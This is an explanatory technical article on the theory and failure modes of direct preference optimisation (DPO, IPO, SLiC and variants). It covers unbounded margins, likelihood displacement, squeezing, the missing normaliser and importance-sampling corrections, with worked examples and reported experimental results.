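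The example depends on the reference model giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero, but language models normally give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. When they do, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and a reward model with those same values would fit the pairs equally well. The two methods therefore allow the same policies if optimisation is perfect and the choice of reward function is unrestricted.

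RLHF and DPO differ in how they select among those policies. RLHF trains a separate reward network, often with its own regularisation, and if the policy starts to produce unfamiliar text, PPO's KL penalty applies to that text. DPO has no such check on text outside its preference dataset, and importance sampling tries to correct this weakness.

### Why DPO's margin has no limit

DPO has a further problem when one response in a pair always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that under the Bradley-Terry model, a response has a 100% chance of winning only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other's. Dividing this difference by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is.

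People rarely all agree, but small samples often make it look as if they do. If 80% of raters would choose one response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous.

The table shows how the three losses respond at β = 0.1. The log-ratio gap is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and z is β times that gap.

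| Log-ratio gap | z | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 16 | 0 |

At a gap of 10, the policy's ratio of the two probabilities is e^10, or about 22,000, times the reference model's. IPO's loss is lowest there, but widening the gap to 50 still removes 98% of DPO's remaining loss and makes the ratio about 5 × 10^21 times the reference model's.

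The pressure to widen the gap weakens as training proceeds. It is proportional to σ(−z), which at β = 0.1 falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a gap of 10 and 0.0067 at a gap of 50. No real run reaches an infinite gap, and a larger β makes the pressure fade at a smaller gap. At β = 0.5, the DPO loss is down to 0.0067 at a gap of 10. β therefore affects how far the policy moves in a given amount of training, but it does not give DPO a finite stopping point.

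Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this problem partly because its reward models fit the labels imperfectly. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

### The rationale for IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to restore a limit. They first showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise the average of log(q/(1 − q)) minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that a response beats an alternative. This transformation exaggerates differences in q near 0 and 1. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31.

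IPO maximises q itself, so the same two improvements add 0.1 and 0.009. Because q never exceeds 1, the KL penalty still has an effect when a response always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues converted this objective into IPO's squared loss on stored pairs.

If there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and one always beats the other, DPO's optimum gives the winner all the probability at any β. IPO's optimum, with β scaled as in the table, gives the winner σ(1/β), which is 52% at β = 10, 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. IPO therefore barely limits the winner's probability at β = 0.1, DPO's usual setting.

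They also trained small policies on three responses, comparing each pair once and labelling the pairs so that they gave a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 steps and ten random seeds, DPO moved all the probability to the top-ranked response at every penalty strength they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong. Each policy had only three parameters, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about language models.

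IPO limits the gap within a pair but does not determine the probability of unseen responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the data compare only y₁ and y₂, although the reference model also covers y₃. Every policy with the right probability ratio between y₁ and y₂ minimises the IPO loss, whatever probability it gives y₃. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses close to the reference model's but does not keep the policy itself close to it.

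Wider coverage would make the solution unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum if the data-collecting policy and the reference model cover the same responses and the trained policy is restricted to those responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for DPO when the data-collecting policy and the reference model give every response some probability. Both theorems concern the loss averaged over the whole sampling distribution, which amounts to unlimited data, whereas the comparisons in a finite dataset include almost none of the possible responses.

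The unlimited margin probably explains only part of the over-optimisation, since SLiC, whose margin is limited, did no better than DPO in the Pythia experiments.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers the unlimited margin together with the lack of constraint on unseen responses. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair, the reference model gives every response some probability, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, the policy must drive the probability of every rejected response to zero to approach the lowest possible DPO loss. The preferred responses need only keep some positive probability. A policy that gives them a probability of one in a million and puts nearly all the rest on text outside the dataset satisfies this condition.

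This result does not require a reference probability of zero, so it is more general than the example from Xu and colleagues. It also allows preferred responses to become very unlikely, as often happens in practice (likelihood displacement). *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the shape of the loss, which is lowest when the rejected response's probability is near zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability.

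### Do trained policies move to unseen responses?

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem small enough to track every possible sequence. The policy was a recurrent neural network that made three choices in a row, much as a language model chooses one token after another. Each choice had three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of these sequences. Then they trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference between two of those three, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

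DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, most of it to a few sequences. With IPO and SLiC, the sequences in the preference pair could lose much of their probability. DPO sometimes kept a lot of probability on the preferred sequence, but repeated runs at the same settings gave noticeably different results. The trends were similar at every β.

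That variation is consistent with a loss that has many equally good solutions. The experiment demonstrates drift, but it can't show whether the drift is harmful because the unseen sequences had no true quality to measure. Rafailov and colleagues also deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data by training on a single pair.

Xu and colleagues' synthetic test had eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one best response to each prompt. The preference pairs covered only some of the prompt-response combinations. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same pairs also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO gave them low probability and learned the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty.

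Xu and colleagues also tested a Llama-2-7B model, already fine-tuned on the general instruction dataset Alpaca, on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. DPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to only 55.4%, compared with 99.5% for PPO. When they fine-tuned the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before running DPO, the share rose to 71.8%. They attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model's own responses and the preference data. But the extra fine-tuning also directly taught the model to give safe answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mismatch.

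DPO's worst failure was on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one epoch, the model wrote many meaningless snippets of code and solved none of the test problems, even when it could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. The fine-tuned model had solved 15.2% before preference training, and PPO raised that to 22.4%. PPO had better information because its reward came from running the policy's own programs against test cases, but this does not explain why DPO made the model so much worse than its starting point. The DPO loss permits a collapse into text unlike either the correct or the incorrect programs, although the pass rates alone cannot establish that this was the cause.

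### Which solution does training reach?

The proofs show which policies minimise the loss, but not which one training will find. In the setting the proofs assume, ordinary gradient descent avoids the degenerate solutions. Suppose each response has its own score θ and a probability proportional to e^θ. Then log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) equals θ_w − θ_l, so a training step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. With a single pair and enough steps, DPO would give all the probability to the preferred response and none to unseen ones.

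Reaching that point would take an extremely long time. A particular 100-token response might have a probability of e^−100 under the reference model. Widening the log-ratio gap to 50 would raise its score by 25 and its probability to about e^−75, which is still negligible. The policy would still produce almost the same outputs as the reference model.

Responses in a real language model share parameters, so a DPO update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. This spreads both the improvements and the damage from preference training to new responses. Shared parameters may prevent some degenerate solutions, since the network cannot set each probability independently, but they may also shift probability to bad responses that the tabular calculation would not affect. Fisch and colleagues expect DPO to degenerate on typical preference datasets without added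 regularisation, but their theorem establishes only that the loss allows it.

Rafailov and colleagues draw on offline reinforcement learning to suggest one way errors could spread. If each token counts as a separate decision, the policy's scores estimate the value of each possible next token. The value of an unfinished response depends on the estimates for all possible next tokens, including tokens that never follow it in the data, so an overestimate for one of them can distort the values of earlier choices. A smaller β gives more influence to the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this mechanism separately.

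The starting model also affects the outcome. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single DPO update and finds that when the rejected response loses probability, where that probability goes depends on how likely the other responses already were and how similar their gradients are. Some of it can go to a response that was already likely but that no rater preferred. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on the HH dialogue data. Probability became concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in, while the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely.

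## Why do preferred responses become less likely, and when does it matter?

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. The loss still improves because the rejected responses' probabilities fall more, making the preferred responses relatively more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

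The log-probability of preferred responses can fall substantially. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that several epochs of DPO on the HH data lowered it by 11.9 nats on average in Pythia-410M, compared with 26.4 nats for rejected responses and 27.6 for unrelated ones. In a more extreme test, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones.

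DPO's loss allows the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to fall as the gap between them widens. But training could also widen the gap by raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's, so the loss alone does not explain why preferred responses become less likely.

### Similar responses

To make a response more likely, training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of that response's log-probability. Write s_w for the preferred response's gradient and s_l for the rejected one's. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along s_w − s_l, which changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

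|s_w|² − s_w · s_l

The first term is the effect of raising the preferred response, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues derived this condition in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) and found that the two gradients usually point in similar directions. Suppose the gradients s_w and s_l have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The preferred response then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both become less likely, but the rejected response falls about five times as fast, so the loss still falls.

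Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Some displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

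Earlier work had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. These runs used only one training example, and the effect also appeared without the fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely, as a simplified example shows. The model has a vector for each possible next token, and scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector with a hidden vector that encodes the text so far. Suppose the token vectors have a single coordinate, running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector by the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is the affirmative direction. If the model began with 60% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 30%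 on "Yes", a move of that size raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from 6 to 16, but changes the three probabilities to 21%, 1% and 78%.

In real models, token vectors have thousands of coordinates and change during training. Razin and colleagues proved a more general version, in which other tokens gain probability according to how well their vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

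For longer responses they proposed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors along the preferred response and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, and uses hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Sets with higher scores consistently produced larger falls, and preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had suggested it in 2024. Pairs with a long rejected response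 tend to have high CHES scores, because hidden vectors from different responses nearly always have a positive dot product.

In the most serious case, safety training made models refuse less often. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model was used to choose between them. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

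The models had no competing goal such as helpfulness. They had also written the training responses themselves, so a mismatch between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data cannot be the main cause, and correcting for that mismatch would not have prevented the damage.

When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by length-adjusted CHES score, refusal rates rose instead of falling. They rose more than when a supervised loss was added to DPO. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

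### Squeezing

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traces displacement to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and an update lowers the log-probability of the last one. The gradient reduces that token's score and raises every other score in proportion to the token's current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The target lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained ten, mostly from the two in the middle. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the target is already unlikely.

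A DPO update also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. If the two responses are single tokens that follow the same text, this upward push exactly cancels the side effects on other tokens' scores. Once longer responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated in this setting.

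Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases and other texts. Almost all of these became less likely during DPO. The exception was a sequence made of the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The model would not necessarily generate this sequence, because each token is predicted from the preferred response and not from the model's own earlier choices. But the rise shows that the model's predictions had become concentrated on the tokens that were already most probable, which Ren and Sutherland think could explain repetitive output.

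Stored responses from another model are often unlikely under the policy, so lowering their probability should cause more squeezing. To make the rejected responses more likely before DPO, Ren and Sutherland tried fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses first. This model did slightly worse before DPO than one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found that the extra fine-tuning did not keep preferred responses more likely in Pythia-410M, where their log-probability fell by 12.2 nats with it and 11.9 without it. The two results are compatible if output quality depends on something other than the probability of the stored responses.

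### The missing normaliser

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that displacement occurs because the DPO loss omits the normaliser Z(x). Without it, no term fixes the total probability of the two responses.

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The training data contain one comparison, in which B beats A, and C never appears. Two policies can then have the same DPO loss:

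| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss at β = 1 | Penalty on the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Displaced | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.405 | 1.06λ |
| Total preserved | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0 |

Both trained policies make B 1.5 times as likely as A, compared with 0.75 times in the reference model, but the displaced policy answers C three times out of four. Im and colleagues add a penalty on changes in the pair's total probability:

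λ · ( log [ (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )²

The displaced policy reduces the total from 0.70 to 0.25. The logarithm of 0.25/0.70 is −1.03, so the penalty is its square, 1.06. The other policy keeps the total at 0.70 and has no penalty.

A real response several hundred tokens long has such a low probability that slight changes per token would dominate this ratio. Im and colleagues therefore replace π(y|x) with π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, in both the DPO loss and the penalty, and call the result N-DPO. This change weakens the guarantee in the example. The sum of two per-token averages is not a share of the policy's total probability, so keeping it constant does not keep unseen responses at their old probability.

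The missing normaliser is another way to describe the directions in which the loss is flat. Because of this flatness, the policy can be displaced without raising the loss. Similarity and squeezing may explain why training would displace it.

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch and compared N-DPO with DPO and DPO-Positive. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to address displacement directly, by subtracting a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval2, and the change from the reference model in average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

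| Model | Win rate: reference | DPO | N-DPO | DPO-Positive | Benchmark change: DPO | N-DPO | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | 18.2% | −2.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 4.4% | −1.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. DPO-Positive protected the benchmark scores but did not improve the win rate over the reference model. Im and colleagues report that N-DPO's relative gain over DPO on Llama was more than 20%, though the win rates in their main comparison differ by 15%.

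Much of the gain may come from length normalisation. Setting λ to zero, which removes only the penalty, lowered N-DPO's length-adjusted win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points. That difference is uncertain, because N-DPO scored 29.4% on Llama in this test but 25.0% in the main comparison.

N-DPO did not reliably reduce displacement either. With Llama, it kept the likelihood of preferred responses about the same throughout training. But in a sample of responses scored with Mistral, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.48 nats under N-DPO and 0.30 under DPO. With OLMo, it fell by 0.38 nats under N-DPO and 0.16 under DPO.

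Im and colleagues also added the penalty to SimPO, which uses the length-normalised log-probability as its reward and has no reference model in its loss. The result, N-SimPO, had slightly lower length-adjusted win rates than SimPO on Mistral and Llama. On OLMo it raised the win rate from 5.2% to 8.7%, but its benchmark average fell 4.8 points below the reference model's, compared with 0.7 points for SimPO.

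### Other remedies

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. One part uses the labels to make individual responses more or less likely, and the other is a regulariser that keeps the implicit rewards of different responses close together. The regulariser needs no labels, so in principle it could cover every possible response, but ordinary DPO computes it only on the pairs in the dataset. Their method, PRO, treats all responses outside the dataset as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the responses in the dataset.

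Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser, any optimal policy must raise the probability of preferred responses relative to unseen ones and lower that of rejected responses relative to unseen ones. In the example, the policy that preserves the total meets this condition, but the displaced policy does not, since it gives B half its reference probability and C 2.5 times its reference probability. When responses are long, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both the policy and the reference model, so its implicit reward is close to zero. In effect, PRO then holds each stored response near its reference probability. Guo and colleagues found that PRO performed as well as DPO or better, and that it also worked with ratings of single responses.

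Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, focus on the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the sum of π_ref · f(t) over all responses, where t = π/π_ref and f(t) = t log t. The function f is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Responses cannot all shrink to 37% of their reference probability, because probabilities must add up to one. But the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the training data, and those can all shrink. Pipano and colleagues prove that they do shrink at the optimum of the objective with this partial penalty, provided some unseen response has a reward at least as high as theirs.

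They recommend a function whose minimum is at t = 1 or above, and choose f(t) = ½(log t)². This changes the implicit reward from β log t to β(log t)/t and gives a loss they call SquaredPO. The function is not convex, but they show that it does not need to be.

Their condition is necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement. In the three-response example with β = 1, the SquaredPO loss is lower for the displaced policy (0.016) than for the one that preserves the total (0.387). SquaredPO can still limit displacement because its loss levels off much sooner than DPO's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred response's probability stays constant. DPO reaches a reward gap of 5, where little loss remains, when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats. SquaredPO reaches the same gap after a fall of 2.9 nats. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pipano and colleagues found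 that SquaredPO produced less displacement than DPO and performed competitively.

DPO gives the preferred and rejected gradients equal weight. Chen and colleagues change the relative weights with a method called reward calibration. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 1 and 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the preferred response stops becoming less likely once its gradient has at least 1.2 times the weight of the rejected one. Above 1.875 times, the rejected response starts to become more likely. Reward calibration sets the weight ratio to the length of the rejected gradient divided by that of the preferred one, which is 1.5 here and always lies between these two limits.

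Reward calibration raised the average benchmark score of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4. The gain was this large mostly because the uncalibrated run had failed. That model scored 22.7% on the science questions in ARC, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. For methods that had trained Mistral successfully without calibration, adding it changed the average by less than half a point. Calibration helped more with Pythia-2.8B's open-ended answers, and a judge preferred the calibrated DPO model to the baseline about 71% of the time.

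Gradient gating, the method proposed in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weakens the update on a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under the policy. At s = 0.2 the gate is almost fully open (g = 0.99), at 0.1 it is half open, and near zero it is almost shut. On Pythia-410M, gating turned the 11.9-nat fall in preferred responses into a rise of 1.2 and cut the loss for unrelated responses from 27.6 nats to 1.4. The margin between preferred and rejected responses grew by 8.5 nats, compared with 14.5 under DPO. IPO, which was not designed to prevent displacement, also limited the fall in preferred responses to 1.0 in this test. Most of DPO's displacement there therefore seems to come from pushing the margin ever wider.

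### When a falling likelihood signals harm

Some decline may also be normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the reference model's samples then resemble those responses, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the preferred responses is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π). KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL divergence, which reverses the order of the distributions in the usual penalty. It is zero at the start of training and positive as soon as the policy changes, so the average log-probability of preferred responses has to fall.

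Suppose the reference model gives two acceptable responses 50% each, and training raises the better one to 80%. The average log-ratio under the reference model is then ½ log 1.6 + ½ log 0.4, or about −0.22, down from 0, even though the policy has improved and no probability has moved to a bad response.

In the TL;DR experiments, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this estimated forward KL. Win rate rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell as their likelihood dropped further. They concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and that improvement requires some decline.

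However, the forward KL does not show which responses gained the probability that others lost. Razin and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on the preferred tokens, so the same formula explains why the probability of "No" collapsed while that of "Yes" rose.

A fall also matters more when the stored response accounts for more of the policy's output. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, preferred responses averaged a log-probability of roughly −140 before DPO. The policy would practically never generate one word for word, so a further fall frees almost no probability for other responses. It matters only if similar responses that the policy does generate also become less likely. A one-token answer, however, can hold most of the policy's probability, so a fall there directly changes the model's output. Refusals may be closer to this case than other long responses are, since many begin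 with the same few words.

Im and colleagues found that a small share of tokens causes much of the displacement in long responses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens stayed within 2.5 nats of their reference log-probability, but the largest fall in a response was typically about 10 nats. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole response 22,000 times less likely. With Mistral, 4.9% of tokens fell by more than 2 nats, and their figures imply that these tokens account for about two-thirds of the net fall. With OLMo, 1.8% of tokens account for a similar share. Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and" were among the most common of these tokens.

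This could explain how DPO improves a model's writing while making the responses in the dataset less likely, because a policy can often punctuate or phrase a sentence differently without making it worse. But the type of token alone doesn't determine whether a change is harmless, since "not" is also a function word and removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Keeping preferred responses likely does not guarantee better output. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a higher likelihood for preferred responses, or a wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected ones, did not consistently improve win rates. DPO-Positive's results on AlpacaEval2 fit that finding.

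A modest fall in the probability of preferred responses is no reason to stop training if the policy's own responses are still improving. The evidence for harm is strongest when both responses in most pairs already have the quality that training is meant to encourage, such as when both are refusals and the aim is to teach the model to refuse. Lowering the probability of the rejected response can then lower that of the preferred one too. A fall is also more worrying if paraphrases of good answers become less likely along with the answers in the training data, while the model's most probable tokens become more likely. Neither log-probabilities nor the training loss can replace evaluation of the policy's own responses.

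## How does importance sampling correct the loss?

A direct alignment algorithm constrains the policy only on stored responses, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF acts on responses the policy generates. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) identify this difference as an important source of over-optimisation. They multiply each pair's loss by a weight meant to correct for it, and call the resulting methods IS-DAAs (IS-DPO for DPO).

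### The penalty inside the loss

A DAA has no separate KL penalty, but its loss contains something similar. Let ρ be the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so that z = βρ. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model and ρ is zero for every pair. Tang and colleagues took the Taylor expansion of the loss around that point:

E[g(βρ)] ≈ g(0) + g′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ · g″(0) · β² · E[ρ²]

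The slope g′(0) is negative, so the linear term rewards the policy for widening the gap in favour of preferred responses. The squared term penalises a gap in either direction, which keeps the policy near the reference model. For a single pair, the expansion of DPO's loss is 0.693 − 0.5z + 0.125z². IPO's loss is already quadratic, so its expansion, 1 − 2z + z², is exact.

The strength of the restraint depends on the ratio of g″(0) to |g′(0)|, which is 0.5 for DPO and 1 for IPO. Near the start of training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the β. Tang and colleagues compared six losses in a controlled summarisation experiment, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold standard. All six reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences, but the squared losses generally needed a smaller β to do so, as expected from the expansion. SLiC fits the scheme less well because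 its hinge loss is a straight line near z = 0, so it has no squared term there and restrains the policy only from z = 1 onwards.

For DPO, the approximation soon becomes inaccurate as z grows. At z = 1 it gives 0.318, close to the true loss of 0.313. At z = 5 it gives 1.32, while the true loss is 0.0067, because the quadratic rises after z = 2 but DPO's loss keeps falling. An argument based on the squared term therefore applies to IPO at any distance from the reference model, but to DPO only while the gaps are small.

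### What the squared term restrains

The effect of the squared term depends on where the pairs come from. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] and s(y) for the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the policy's parameters. For two responses drawn independently from the same distribution μ, the gradient of ½ρ² is (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(s₁ − s₂). Multiplying out and averaging gives

E_μ[∇ ½ρ²] = 2 · E_μ[ℓ·s] − 2 · E_μ[ℓ] · E_μ[s]

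If μ is the current policy, the average of s is zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one and the changes in them must cancel. The remaining term, 2 · E_π[ℓ·s], is twice the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so the squared term acts as a KL penalty on pairs from the current policy.

Tang and colleagues print this result without the factor of 2. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved in *VarGrad* that half the variance of the log-ratio has the same gradient as the KL divergence. ½E[ρ²] equals the full variance, so its gradient is twice that of the KL divergence, which confirms the factor. With this factor, if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and reward differences are small, a DPO step on the policy's own pairs moves the parameters along (β/2) · ∇(E[r] − β · KL). This is the gradient of the RLHF objective with its usual KL coefficient, scaled by β/2.

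Now suppose the pairs come from the reference model. The average of ℓ over those responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), and the average of s is no longer zero, so

E_ref[∇ ½ρ²] = 2 · E_ref[ℓ·s] + 2 · KL(π_ref‖π) · E_ref[s]

Because training moves the parameters against the gradient, the extra term lowers the probability of responses the reference model would typically write, both preferred and rejected. The term grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which have no labels.

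The extra term, however, acts together with the 2 · E_ref[ℓ·s] part of the gradient. Suppose the reference model gives two responses almost 50% probability each, and the policy has lowered them to 18% and 2.5%. Their log-ratios are −1 and −3, and KL(π_ref‖π) is 2. The 2 · E_ref[ℓ·s] part pushes the two responses up with strengths of 1 and 3, and the extra term pushes each of them down with a strength of 2. Together they push the 18% response down by 1 and the 2.5% response up by 1.

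The squared term thus evens out the two log-ratios but doesn't control their common level. It fails to restore the pair's lost probability more than it removes any, because the extra term cancels the upward push that would have restored both responses. Meanwhile, 79% of the policy's output has moved to other responses, where a real KL penalty would have most of its effect. The part of the loss that should have prevented drift is therefore insensitive to unseen responses, the same problem that the null space of the loss describes.

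Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional counterexample in which the squared loss fails as a substitute for the KL divergence. The reference distribution was a curve with three humps, and the policy was the same curve shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. They averaged the squared loss over samples from a third distribution. Both the squared loss and the KL divergence were zero when there was no shift, but the squared loss had other minima far from zero shift, where gradient descent could settle while the KL divergence remained large.

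They also tracked the squared loss and the KL divergence while training a summarisation model. The two rose together when β was large, but when β was small the policy drifted further and the relationship weakened. Even where they moved together, the KL divergence was about ten times as large, ranging from roughly 0.3 to 30 while the squared loss went from 0.03 to 3. A small absolute change in the squared loss could therefore accompany a large change in drift.

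### Reweighting old samples

Sampling new pairs from the policy would make the squared term a proper KL penalty, but it would require generating text and collecting new labels throughout training. Importance sampling estimates the same average from the old samples. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) dates the method's first use to 1950, when physicists needed to estimate the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield.

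Let P be the distribution of interest (the target) and Q the distribution that produced the samples (the proposal). The average of any function f under P is

E_P[f(y)] = Σ_y P(y) · f(y) = Σ_y Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · f(y) = E_Q[ (P(y)/Q(y)) · f(y) ]

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. Suppose the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the current policy answers A 20% of the time and B 80%. Every stored A then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and every stored B has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Among 100 stored answers, the 80 As count as 20 and the 20 Bs count as 80, which matches the policy's proportions.

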